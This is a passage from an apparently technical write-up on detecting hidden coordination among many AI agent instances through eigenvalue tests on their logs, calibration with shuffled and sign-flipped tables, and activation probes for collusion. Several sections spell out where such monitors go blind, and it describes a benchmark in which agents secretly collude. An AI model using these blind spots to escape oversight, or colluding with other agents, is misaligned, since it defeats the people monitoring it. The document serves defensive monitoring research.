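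Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. The same odd pattern in two companies' models is therefore weak evidence of contact between the models, and a second model is not an independent control for the first.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Part of this correlation arises because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, on questions that resolve "yes" 40% of the time, their errors would still correlate at 0.73. Kim's comparison avoids this problem by counting matching wrong answers and stating the rate expected by chance.

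Instances that can see each other's choices may also converge without being told to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. When the study appeared in *Science Advances*, Öz (2026) reported in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

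For nearly all the models, the probability of picking the first option followed one formula,

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the average choice, from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". The expected new choice is tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. A slight majority therefore grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below. For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size.

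In most of the models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the level required for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to perception. Agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length, but became worse at noticing a weak one as the list grew. If so, the limits for these older models are probably a poor guide to those of current ones. City St George's describes a related study in which groups of agents converged on one word of a pair. The group size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. For one pair, groups of six or more Llama agents settled on the word that individual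 agents did not prefer.

If the whole fleet settles on one option, centring removes this kind of agreement, so a covariance test won't detect it. But suppose the fleet consists of two equal pools that can't see each other, and each pool settles 20 arbitrary choices on its own. The pools will differ on about ten of them. Those ten columns are then perfectly correlated and, after scaling, produce an eigenvalue of at least 10, far above any alarm level in the earlier examples. The instances did influence one another, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they shared a goal.

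### Finding the cause of an outlier

An outlier shows that many instances share something, but it doesn't show that any of them coordinated. To find out what they share, an operator can change one suspected cause at a time and check whether the outlier changes with it.

Ali did this in a second experiment, in which 24 models each answered 500 questions. The noise edge was the wrong standard here because strong models do well on most questions and weak ones do badly. In one version of the table, the edge was 25.4, but simulated models that differed only in overall skill typically had a second eigenvalue of 28.2. In the original data, the second eigenvalue was 49.9, more than differences in skill could explain even when the simulations allowed for guessing. It may reflect knowledge that only some of the models had.

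Ali then moved each correct answer to a different letter and left the question unchanged. The pattern followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16), so it came from a preference among letters. Much of it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. Without that model, the eigenvalue fell to 35.0. When Ali counted only questions that a model got right in every arrangement, a marginal excess remained, but it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates. Inspecting the first eigenvalue alone could not have distinguished these explanations.

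An operator can apply the same approach to a fleet.

To test whether the sampler is causing an outlier eigenvalue, the operator can give every request its own random seed. This leaves the distribution of each answer unchanged, so users lose nothing. If the outlier disappears, the sampler caused it. This happened in Ali's runs with Qwen2.5-7B, where the top eigenvalue was 10.00 with a shared seed and 2.56 with independent seeds.

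The operator can limit the comparison to instances that have the same prompt, tools and model version, or subtract the average of each such group. Any outlier that remains can't come from differences in those settings. However, subtracting the average also removes any hidden behaviour that all members of a group show equally. It is safer to assign prompts to instances at random and then check whether the signal follows the prompt.

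The operator can replay a set of tasks by recording their inputs and giving them to fresh instances that can't communicate. If the same pattern returns, the instances didn't need to communicate to produce it. If it doesn't, the cause was probably something in the live fleet that the replay left out, such as messages between agents, a shared tool or a news event. Restoring these one at a time can help narrow down the cause.

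A replay can be much smaller than the original fleet because the operator already has an estimate of the direction. In the fleet of 5,000 instances with a signal of θ = 0.5, the estimated direction has a squared overlap of 0.5 with the true one, so the signal adds 0.25 to the variance along the estimate. By the three-standard-error rule, about 290 replayed tasks are enough to see whether that extra variance returns. The replay must use new outputs because the operator used the original ones to estimate the direction.

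*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers some statistical controls for cases where an operator has only old logs and can't run an experiment. In the study, agents in groups of ten each proposed a number, and each group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Since they all received the same feedback, their guesses could move together without any communication.

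Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One broke the link between each agent and its own history. The other shifted the agents' histories in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's habits but removed any alignment between agents. A separate statistical model included a term for each round to account for the common feedback. With plain instructions, the groups showed strong patterns over time but little coordinated alignment. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles, still without exchanging messages.

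These shuffles are useful but can't identify the cause on their own. Shifting histories in time destroys alignment whether it came from a news event or from secret messages. An operator can subtract the effects of known events, but not of unrecorded ones.

If training gave every copy the same hidden tendency, isolated copies will reproduce it during replay without communicating, just as they would reproduce a harmless habit of style. A successful replay therefore shows that the copies don't need a secret channel to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is safe.

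## Bursts, counts and heavy tails

An outlier eigenvalue can come from shared prompts and seeds that move many instances together, or from a single instance whose log is long or erratic enough. The plain model rules out the second case by assuming that noise is light-tailed and has equal variance in every row, but real logs rarely meet these assumptions.

### Large single entries

Suppose first that the noise entries are independent and all follow one distribution with variance 1. According to *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (2016), a finite second moment is enough to give the bulk the Marchenko–Pastur shape, but the Tracy–Widom result for the largest eigenvalue requires a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power of an entry). Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007) proved in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues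 of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* that for power-law tails with an exponent below 4, where the fourth moment is infinite, the top eigenvalues of XᵀX behave like the squares of the largest entries.

Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, explain why the limit is 4. They take an ordinary noise table and set one entry to a large value S. The top eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge until S exceeds (np)^(1/4), and then moves to (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) with θ = S²/n. One extreme entry therefore has the same effect on the top eigenvalue as a shared signal of strength θ. If the tail exponent is μ, the largest of np entries is on the order of (np)^(1/μ), which stays below (np)^(1/4) in large tables only when μ is above 4.

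For 10,000 instances and 1,000 features, the critical size is 56 standard deviations.

A finite fourth moment offers little protection in tables of realistic size. Biroli and colleagues simulated symmetric tables with a tail exponent of 5 and found that a table with 1,000 rows still had a 75% chance of containing an entry above the critical size. They also estimate that noise alone would produce a top eigenvalue of about 8, compared with a bulk edge of 2.9, in intraday returns for 500 stocks over 1,000 time periods with a tail exponent of 3.

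Log features usually have an upper limit, such as a cap on tokens, so all their moments are finite and the theorem's condition formally holds. A more useful check is whether any entry exceeds (np)^(1/4) standard deviations.

### One talkative instance

A log vector can also be long without containing any extreme entry. Let y be one instance's log vector after centring and scaling, let L be its squared length, and let W be the sample covariance matrix of the other rows. Adding the row gives W + yyᵀ/n. By the same determinant argument that explains the BBP transition, a number z outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of the new matrix when

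yᵀ(zI − W)⁻¹y = n.

Since y is independent of the other rows, the left-hand side is close to L times the average of 1/(z − λ) over the bulk. To the right of the bulk, this average is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/(√γ + γ). The equation therefore has a solution there only if L exceeds n(√γ + γ), or

L > √(np) + p.

For 10,000 instances and 1,000 features, the critical value is about 4,160. An ordinary log vector has a squared length of about 1,000, so a vector slightly more than twice the usual length creates an outlier by itself, whatever its direction.

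The outlier appears exactly where a shared signal of strength θ = (L − p)/n would put it. An instance with three times the usual length has L = 9,000 and θ = 0.8, which gives a top eigenvalue of 2.03, above the bulk edge of 1.73. The eigenvalue would be the same if all 10,000 instances shifted by 0.89 standard deviations along one axis, half of them in each direction.

The operator can distinguish the two cases by looking at how much each instance contributes. The squared entries of the left singular vector of X add up to 1 and give each instance's share of the pattern. The talkative instance has a share of

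(1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + 1/θ),

which is 38% here. If the whole fleet carried the signal, no instance would have much more than 0.1%. One divided by the sum of the squared shares is a convenient summary, because it is small when a few rows dominate. In this example it is about 7 for the talkative instance, 600 for a signal of the same strength in 100 instances, and 3,700 for one in the whole fleet. The contrast remains even close to the critical length: at L = 4,500, the talkative instance still has a share of about 5%.

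A simple check is to delete the row and repeat the PCA. If the outlier disappears, it was not evidence of shared behaviour, although that one log may still be worth reading.

In practice, many instances differ in scale. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2023) model this in *Extreme eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices under generalized elliptical models with applications* by multiplying each row of noise by its own random factor ξ. If ξ has no upper limit, the top eigenvalue grows in proportion to the largest ξ² even when there is no signal. This happens even if ξ² has exponential tails and all its moments are finite, so a finite fourth moment is not enough to keep the top eigenvalue bounded when the entries in a row share a scale. A signal of fixed strength cannot stand out in such data, however large the table, because the noise eigenvalues keep growing as the table grows.

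If ξ has an upper limit, the top eigenvalue stays bounded, but its fluctuations may follow a normal or Weibull distribution instead of the Tracy–Widom. In that case, the usual alarm threshold, which assumes Tracy–Widom fluctuations, is wrong.

### How uneven real logs are

Several large studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how people and agents use language models, but they count requests and sessions and do not build log vectors for a fleet. The closest match, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), collected 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls and the average was 101, while the top 1% had more than about 1,400. Tool calls that took over a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time.

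The tool-call counts fit a log-normal distribution fairly well, meaning that their logarithms are roughly normally distributed. A log-normal distribution with the same median and average has 25th, 90th and 99th percentiles of 8, 213 and 1,225 calls, compared with observed values of 8, 176 and 1,438. Among 10,000 sessions drawn from this distribution, the largest would have about 12,600 calls. That is 31 standard deviations above the average, which is still too small to create an outlier eigenvalue on its own.

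The same session would also cause trouble as a row. Suppose most features are totals whose noise variance is proportional to the number of tool calls. A session at the 99th percentile then has 14 times the average variance and a squared length of about 14,000, more than three times the critical value. The largest session has about 120 times the average variance. Because the top eigenvalue is at least L/n for any row of squared length L, this session alone would push it to at least 12. In logs like these, long rows are a greater danger than stray entries.

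Measurements of output length conflict on how heavy the tail is. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. Prompt lengths had long power-law tails, but the lengths of most models' ordinary answers were close to exponential, a tail light enough that single entries are harmless. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports on 1,000 prompts with 100 generated answers each. The exponential distribution adequately fitted 10.7% of the prompts, the log-normal 60.3%, and the log-t, which has a much heavier tail, 93.1%. On average, the 99th percentile was almost 11 times the median.

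Both findings can be right, because one concerns a mixture of many prompts and the other concerns repeated answers to the same prompt. Without a token limit, a log-t distribution has no finite average. Operators who repeat one task across many instances should therefore expect more extreme lengths than they would predict from mixed traffic.

Activity is also concentrated among a few users. In one workload that Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, most of whom sent relatively few while a small number sent very many. Prompt lengths ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens.

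When the columns are time windows, a busy window can have the same effect as a busy instance. By symmetry, a single column creates an outlier when its squared length exceeds √(np) + n. With 10,000 instances and 10,000 windows, this threshold is only twice the typical squared length. If the counts are Poisson, their variance equals their mean, so a window with slightly more than twice the usual traffic is enough. Subtracting the fleet average in each window doesn't help, because the extra variance remains.

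Bursts of that size occur. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests and found that for small models the busiest 5% of seconds sometimes carried 15–18% of an hour's requests, which is at least three times the average rate. Published figures on bursts of errors in agent logs are much harder to find.

### Counts

In a table of Poisson counts, the noise variance differs from cell to cell because the expected counts do. Scaling only the columns can't correct this, because the variance also depends on how active each instance is. *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (Landa, Zhang and Kluger, 2021) rescales rows and columns together, without knowing the true rates in advance. For n instances and p features, the method has three steps.

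1. Find a positive factor for every row and every column so that the rescaled table has row sums of p and column sums of n. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm does this by rescaling the columns, then the rows, and repeating until both sets of sums are right.
2. Multiply the rows and columns of the original table by the square roots of these factors.
3. Count the singular values above √n + √p.

The method works because a Poisson count is an estimate of its own variance. After the second step, the noise has an average variance of about 1 in every row and column. Landa and colleagues prove that this is enough to restore the Marchenko–Pastur bulk and its edge, even if the variance still differs between individual cells. In their simulated table of 300 by 1,000 counts with ten hidden components, the raw eigenvalues declined gradually with no clear gap, but after biwhitening, ten were well separated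 from the rest.

The method does not subtract averages, so ordinary behaviour appears as a component. If all instances have the same mix of activities and differ only in how much they do, ordinary behaviour forms one component, and a shared signal would add a second. An unusually active instance no longer stands out, because its row factor absorbs the extra activity. Instances that do different kinds of work add further components, which may be harmless.

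The threshold in the rescaled table is again √γ, but signal strength is now measured relative to counting noise. A 10% change in a rate moves a feature with an average count of 100 by one standard deviation, but a feature with an average count of 1 by only 0.1 standard deviations. Longer logging periods raise average counts, which makes the same relative change easier to detect.

The proof requires the expected counts to stay away from zero and within a fixed ratio of one another. Tool counts may violate this badly. Zhu and colleagues observed 54 different tools in Claude Code sessions, but three of them accounted for over 80% of the calls, so most tool columns would be mostly zeros. Merging the rare tools into one column helps, but could hide a behaviour that involves just one of them.

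Real counts may also vary more than Poisson counts. Zhang and colleagues found this in millisecond arrival counts for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and used the negative binomial distribution to describe those counts. If the true variance is twice the mean, biwhitening for Poisson data leaves every noise eigenvalue twice as large as it should be. With γ = 0.1, the edge would be at 3.46 instead of 1.73, and the alarm would go off at every check. Landa and colleagues extend their method to any variance of the form a + bm + cm², where m is the expected count. This covers the negative binomial, but the operator has to know or estimate a, b and c.

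### Instances with different noise levels

Dividing every count by the session's length is a simpler way to handle long sessions, but it makes the short sessions noisy instead. The variance of a tool's share of calls is about 13 times as high in a session with 8 calls as in one with 101.

If the operator can estimate each instance's noise variance, dividing each row by its noise standard deviation makes the noise equal across rows. The noisier rows then contain as much noise as the others but less signal. Dividing by the variance instead reduces their influence further. The next table shows the signal strength needed with 10,000 instances and 1,000 features. The noise variance is 1 for half of the instances and 4 for the other half, and the signal is equally strong in both halves. The figures come from the same extension of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's argument as the thresholds for clustered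 instances.

| Treatment of rows | Detection threshold θ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04 |
| Divide by standard deviation | 0.51 |
| Divide by variance | 0.43 |

Mergny, Ko and Krzakala (2024), in *Spectral Phase Transition and Optimal PCA in Block-Structured Spiked Models*, prove a similar result for the Wigner model of pairwise measurements, where the noise level differs between blocks of the table. They divide each entry by its noise variance and subtract a correction from the diagonal. PCA on the resulting table detects signals down to the best threshold known for efficient methods. They also cite a proof that PCA on the raw table, or on entries divided by their standard deviations, always needs a stronger signal.

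With many features, the noise variances are easy to estimate. If an instance's noise is equally strong in all 1,000 features, its squared length divided by 1,000 gives the variance to within about 4.5%.

### Clipping, ranks and equal lengths

An operator can also limit the influence of large values without modelling the noise. The table compares four ways to do this at γ = 0.1. The thresholds are for Gaussian noise and a signal spread thinly over many features, where ordinary PCA needs θ = 0.316.

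| Remedy | Noise problem it addresses | Threshold θ | What it can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at two standard deviations | Extreme entries | 0.320 | Rare, very large values |
| Replace values with ranks | Extreme entries, and long rows if γ is below ¼ | 0.331 | Changes in one feature's spread |
| Scale rows to equal length | Long rows | 0.316 | Overall activity or variability |
| Tyler's covariance estimate | Long rows with an uneven baseline | probably close to 0.316 | Overall activity or variability |

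Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. It loses almost no sensitivity when the noise is Gaussian, and with heavy tails it can lower the detection threshold, like the noise transformations described earlier. But it may not limit the influence of a talkative instance. If each of 1,000 features is 2.5 standard deviations from its average, the squared length is 6,250, and clipping at three standard deviations changes nothing. Clipping also weakens the signal from behaviour that consists of rare large events, such as an occasional enormous file transfer.

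Ranking each value within its column gives every column the same flat distribution, however heavy its original tail. Once the ranks are scaled to variance 1, no entry can exceed √3 in size, so a row's squared length is at most 3p. With 10,000 instances and 1,000 features, that limit is 3,000, below the critical value of 4,160, so no single instance can create an outlier. When γ is above ¼, the critical value falls below 3p and the limit no longer rules this out. Ranking erases a signal that changes only one feature's spread, as does scaling by the current standard deviation. It also works poorly for low counts, where many instances tie.

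Scaling every row to the same length produces what *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* calls spatial signs. This scaling cancels the random factors that Ding and colleagues study and keeps every row below the critical length. It barely changes the threshold for Gaussian noise, because log vectors with 1,000 features already vary in length by only about 2%. If the noise levels differ but the signal does not, scaling has the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation, which gave a threshold of 0.51 in the example with two noise levels. Scaling does little about a single extreme entry in a row of otherwise ordinary length.

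The monograph also covers two related covariance estimates. Tyler's estimate measures each vector's length relative to the estimated baseline covariance, so a vector does not count as unusually long just because it lies along a direction that normally has high variance. This estimate requires more instances than features. The multivariate Kendall's tau matrix scales the differences between pairs of instances to equal length, which avoids estimating a centre that outliers might distort.

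The effect of equal-length scaling depends on whether the operator centres the data first. Suppose a hidden behaviour makes some instances do 20% more of everything, including writing longer outputs. Their vectors of raw totals point in the same direction as everyone else's but are 20% longer, so scaling before centring erases the behaviour. Biwhitening does the same through its row factors. If the operator centres first, the extra activity becomes a shift along the direction of the average log, which equal-length scaling weakens but doesn't erase. Even after centring, though, equal-length scaling erases a behaviour that makes instances more erratic without moving them in any particular direction.

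The operator can avoid this loss by recording the logarithm of each session's length before scaling, then monitoring that value separately. Taking the logarithm removes most of the heavy tail, as the log-normal fit to the tool-call counts suggests. Because log length is a single known feature, comparing fleet averages would detect even a small common shift.

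## Calibrating a fleet-wide test, and what other detectors add

Most of the alarm levels so far come from theorems that assume independent, evenly noisy data. Real logs only approximate such data, even after clipping and whitening. An operator can instead calibrate the test on the logs by making many artificial tables that keep the real table's irregularities but contain no shared signal.

### A complete test

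An operator could run the following test once a week on the fleet of 5,000 instances with 500 features each.

1. Choose the features before looking at the week's logs, because picking the ones that look unusual would raise the false-alarm rate. Take logarithms of counts and durations, and drop columns that hardly vary.
2. Remove known common causes. Subtract from each log vector the average for instances with the same prompt, tools and model version, then whiten the result with logs from a reference period.
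3. Set the alarm level using artificial tables that go through the same processing.
4. Compare the largest eigenvalue with the alarm level. Separately, compare the fleet's average log vector from before step 2 with its average in the reference period, because the covariance test misses a shift that all instances share.
5. If the eigenvalue is above the alarm level, check whether a few instances account for most of the pattern. If not, examine the top direction and each instance's score along it.

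The scores in step 5 are useful even when they are too noisy to identify individual participants. For a signal with θ = 0.5 in this fleet, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas imply that the estimated scores correlate at about 0.45 with the true ones. With 5,000 instances, the random error of a correlation is about 0.014, so if the signal comes entirely from one recorded cause, such as the data centre that hosts each instance, comparing the scores with that record will easily reveal it. The operator should therefore check the scores against every recorded property before anyone reads a transcript.

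### Alarm levels from artificial tables

Horn introduced the idea of comparing data with artificial tables in 1965, calling it parallel analysis. Dobriban and Owen's *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) explains that Horn simulated independent data with the same variances as the real features and set the cut-off at the average of the simulated top eigenvalues. Pure noise exceeds that average almost half the time. Later users prefer the 95th percentile.

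A popular version shuffles the real data instead of simulating new data. The operator permutes the entries of each column separately, so every feature keeps its values but loses its link to the other features. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved this works when the table has many features and each signal affects more than a few of them. Shuffling turns a signal spread across many features into a little extra noise. With 500 features, a signal of θ = 0.5 raises the average variance by 0.1%, which moves the edge of the shuffled eigenvalues from 1.732 to 1.734. The same signal produces an eigenvalue of 1.80 in the unshuffled table.

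If the signal affects only one feature, shuffling leaves that feature's variance unchanged. The shuffled tables then have the same large eigenvalue as the real one, so the test does not raise an alarm.

Strong signals can also hide weaker ones, a problem statisticians call shadowing. Suppose the operator has failed to remove a harmless pattern with θ = 50, such as the difference between instances that write code and those that write letters. Shuffling spreads its variance over the whole table, which raises the noise level by 10% and the edge to 1.91. The weaker signal at 1.80 is then below the edge, so the test misses it.

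Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, randomly flip the signs of entries instead of moving them. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric about zero, a flipped noise table has the same distribution as the original. The original table's top eigenvalue is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the top eigenvalues of the flipped tables. If the operator makes 99 flipped tables and raises an alarm only when the original's top eigenvalue exceeds all of theirs, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% for a table of any size.

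| How to make an artificial table | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate independent features | Each feature's variance | Tail shapes, all correlations, noisier and quieter instances |
| Shuffle each column | Each feature's values | All correlations, noisier and quieter instances |
| Flip each entry's sign | The size of every entry | All correlations |
| Flip blocks of entries together | Sizes, and correlations within a block | Correlations between blocks |
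| Shuffle whole logs between two periods | Correlations between features, tail shapes | Differences between the periods |
| Simulate from a fitted baseline | Whatever the fitted model includes | Everything else |

Column shuffling and entrywise sign flips destroy harmless correlations along with the signal, so on raw logs both would raise an alarm at every check. They become useful only after the data are whitened and group averages are removed. Block flips can preserve some harmless correlations, but the blocks must not be too large. If a block contains all of an instance's features, flipping it leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, and the test can never raise an alarm.

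Shuffling whole logs avoids the problem of correlated features. The operator pools this week's logs with those from the reference period, randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes and repeats the whole analysis. Keeping each log intact preserves heavy tails and the correlations between features. Logs from the same customer should stay together, because otherwise the shuffle destroys their dependence. Like whitening, this test cannot detect a signal that was equally strong in both periods, and it also responds to harmless changes such as a software update.

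Each simulation from a fitted baseline must generate a new reference period, because errors in the estimated baseline raise the noise edge. With 5,000 logs in each period, the edge rises from 1.73 to 2.55. For Gaussian logs, the true baseline cancels out of the whitened eigenvalues, so simulating two tables of independent Gaussian noise is enough. For other data, the fitted model must also have realistic tails, as in Ali's simulations of right-or-wrong answers.

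### How shuffling can cause false alarms

Shuffling the entries within each column gives every instance the same average noise level, which can make noise look like signal. Hong and colleagues give the example of a pure-noise table with 500 rows and 800 columns, in which half the rows have a variance of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The edge formula for rows with different noise levels puts the table's largest noise eigenvalue at about 3.55. After shuffling, every row has an average variance of 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue is only about 2.57. Compared with the shuffled table, the real one therefore appears to contain many signals, although it has none. Flipping signs keeps each row's noise level and so gives the correct edge.

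The same difference appears with the talkative instance described earlier, whose log vector alone creates an eigenvalue of 2.03 in a fleet of 10,000. Shuffling scatters its large entries over many rows and leaves the alarm level near 1.73, so the instance triggers a false alarm. Flipping signs keeps the row intact, so the flipped tables also have top eigenvalues near 2.03. This prevents the false alarm but hides any shared signal weaker than θ = 0.8, so the operator should still rescale or remove such rows before running the test.

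Removing common causes can itself cause a false alarm. Suppose the 5,000 instances come in 500 groups of ten, and the operator subtracts each group's average. The ten deviations in each group then add up to zero, so the table behaves like one with only 4,500 independent rows. With pure Gaussian noise, its top eigenvalue averages about 1.592. Shuffling whole columns breaks this constraint and gives a 1% alarm level of about 1.572, so noise alone triggers the alarm about 99 times in 100. Shuffling each column only within groups keeps the deviations adding up to zero and gives the correct level.

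Hong and colleagues also compared the methods on 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths, a real dataset about as large as a fleet might produce. The noise varied across both spectra and wavelengths. When they compared each eigenvalue with its counterpart in the artificial tables, shuffling gave 133 components and sign flips gave four. The true number is unknown, but 133 seems far too many, since only about four eigenvalues visibly rise above the rest.

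### Testing every hour

An hourly monitor performs 8,760 tests a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the operator can divide 5% by the year's 8,760 hourly tests and run each test at a false-alarm rate of about 0.0006%. This works even when successive tests use overlapping logs. Lowering the rate by a factor of some 1,750 raises the alarm level in the fleet of 5,000 only from 1.747 to about 1.773, because the upper tail of the Tracy–Widom distribution falls off quickly. The power against a signal of θ = 0.5 drops from about 99% to 88%, but it is back to 99% for a signal about 10% stronger (θ = 0.55).

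This advantage depends on the theoretical tail being correct for real logs. Checking a rate of 0.0006% directly with sign flips requires about 175,000 artificial tables. An operator who makes only a few hundred can check the middle of the distribution but has to trust the theory for the far tail.

Testing each hour separately also wastes evidence when a signal persists. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a way to accumulate it, though they leave testing the method to future work. Each hour's test gives a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The operator starts with a score of 1 and each hour multiplies it by

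F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

If there is no signal and each p-value is valid given the past, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.78, so eight hours in a row with that p-value would trigger an alarm, though none would alone. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.64.

In a fleet that behaves normally for months, the score becomes extremely small. A typical quiet hour reduces it by about a quarter, so after one quiet day it is usually below a thousandth. If a signal started later, the score would first have to recover from this decline. The operator could restart the score every day, but each restart would need its own share of the false-alarm budget.

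Dörnemann, Kokoszka and colleagues, in *Monitoring for a Phase Transition in a Time Series of Wigner Matrices*, give a test for a signal that starts at an unknown time. The operator first records the top eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ of m tables from a period without a detectable signal. After k further tables, the test statistic is

Γ(k) = √m/(m + k) · [sum of the k new eigenvalues − (k/m) · sum of the m old ones] / V.

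The divisor V measures how far the running total of the old eigenvalues strayed from a straight line. If eigenvalues from neighbouring hours tend to be high or low together, both the numerator and V grow. Their ratio therefore has a known limiting distribution, and the operator doesn't have to estimate how strongly successive hours depend on one another. The alarm goes off the first time Γ(k) exceeds a fixed cut-off. For large tables and long training periods, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs, equals the chosen rate, and the test detects a lasting signal above the threshold with near certainty.

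The proof covers Wigner matrices, such as tables of similarity scores between pairs of instances, but not sample covariance matrices of log vectors. It also requires ordinary behaviour to be stable over time, so the operator would first have to remove daily and weekly patterns. The guarantee does not cover a signal that stays below the threshold in every table. To detect such a signal, the operator would still need to stack the logs.

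### Planting signals of known strength

A calibrated alarm level controls false alarms but doesn't show which signals the monitor would miss. To measure that, the operator can plant a signal and see how often the alarm goes off. Hong and colleagues did this with simulated tables of 500 rows and 300 columns, running each method on 100 tables at each signal strength. With no signal planted, shuffling gave false alarms on 2 of the 100 tables, and a method that adjusts the correlation matrix gave them on all 100. Sign flips gave none, and detected weak signals more often than the other methods that had no false alarms.

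An operator can plant signals in real logs, which have the tails and dependence that simulations leave out. The simplest way is to copy a week's table, add a small multiple of a chosen direction to some rows, and rerun the whole test. In the fleet of 5,000, shifting 500 instances by the same 2.4 noise standard deviations produces a signal of θ = 0.5 after centring. If that shift is spread evenly over 500 features, each feature moves by about 0.1 standard deviations.

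If 90 of 100 planted signals set off the alarm, the estimated power is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The trials should use several weeks of logs and many signal directions, because whitening makes some directions much easier to detect than others. The operator should plant each signal before whitening the data and subtracting group averages, since either step could remove part of it.

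The result also shows how much sensitivity the test loses to unmodelled dependence. In the plain model, a 1% test on this fleet reaches 50% power at a θ of about 0.4. If planted signals need a θ of 0.8 to reach 50%, the fleet behaves roughly like one with 1,250 independent instances, because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows.

To test whether the features capture a behaviour in the first place, the operator can instruct a random subset of instances to do something harmless, such as pausing slightly longer before a certain type of tool call, and process their logs in the usual way. Adding numbers to a finished table does not test this. A monitor that cannot detect the instructed behaviour might have enough instances but the wrong features. The operator has to exclude these logs from later reference periods, or whitening will reduce the monitor's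 sensitivity to similar behaviour.

### Is activation noise Marchenko–Pastur?

Some detectors for language models already use the Marchenko–Pastur law to describe noise. For each of the most recent tokens in a single output, *EigenTrack* joins the hidden activations from several layers into one long vector. It computes the eigenvalues of the table of these vectors and summarises them in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur density. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, classifies the output from the sequence of summaries.

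The usual measure of such a classifier is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the best version reached 0.82 to 0.94 when detecting hallucinations and 0.85 to 0.96 when detecting questions from an unfamiliar domain.

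The paper justifies its noise baseline by arguing that layer normalisation and training leave activations centred and only weakly correlated across dimensions. But layer normalisation centres each token's vector across its own coordinates, which doesn't make each coordinate average zero across tokens or remove correlations between coordinates. The power-law spectra that Jha and Reagen measured are far from the Marchenko–Pastur shape. The rows are not independent either, since a model computes each token's activations from the tokens before it.

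The shape of the table makes the mismatch worse. The window works best at 25 to 50 tokens. With 50 tokens and a single layer of 4,096 dimensions, γ is about 82, and independent noise of variance 1 would produce 50 non-zero eigenvalues between roughly 65 and 101. Ordinary text would fail a test against this baseline because a few directions usually carry much of the variance. The paper also gives the detection threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √γ) instead of θ > σ²√γ, which is the confusion between θ and 1 + θ described earlier.

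So the baseline is not justified as a null distribution, and an operator could not use it to set a false-alarm rate. The classifier only requires the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law to differ between the two kinds of output, whatever the reason, and it learns how to use that difference from the labelled examples.

The labels also have a weakness, because the experiment produced hallucinations by asking the model a question unrelated to the passage it had been given. A classifier could score well by recognising the mismatched question, even if it detected nothing about the accuracy of the answer.

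### Probes for collusion

Activations can also reveal what agents leave out of their messages. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting secret collusion in small groups of agents. Its training set has 50 scenarios across 17 fields, including one in which a hospital committee chooses who receives a liver. Four agents discuss two options in public and then vote. In the collusion runs, two of them have secret instructions to push for the worse option and can first agree on their tactics in a private channel. After removing the collusion runs in which the agents did not collude, the researchers had 36 left, along with 50 honest runs.

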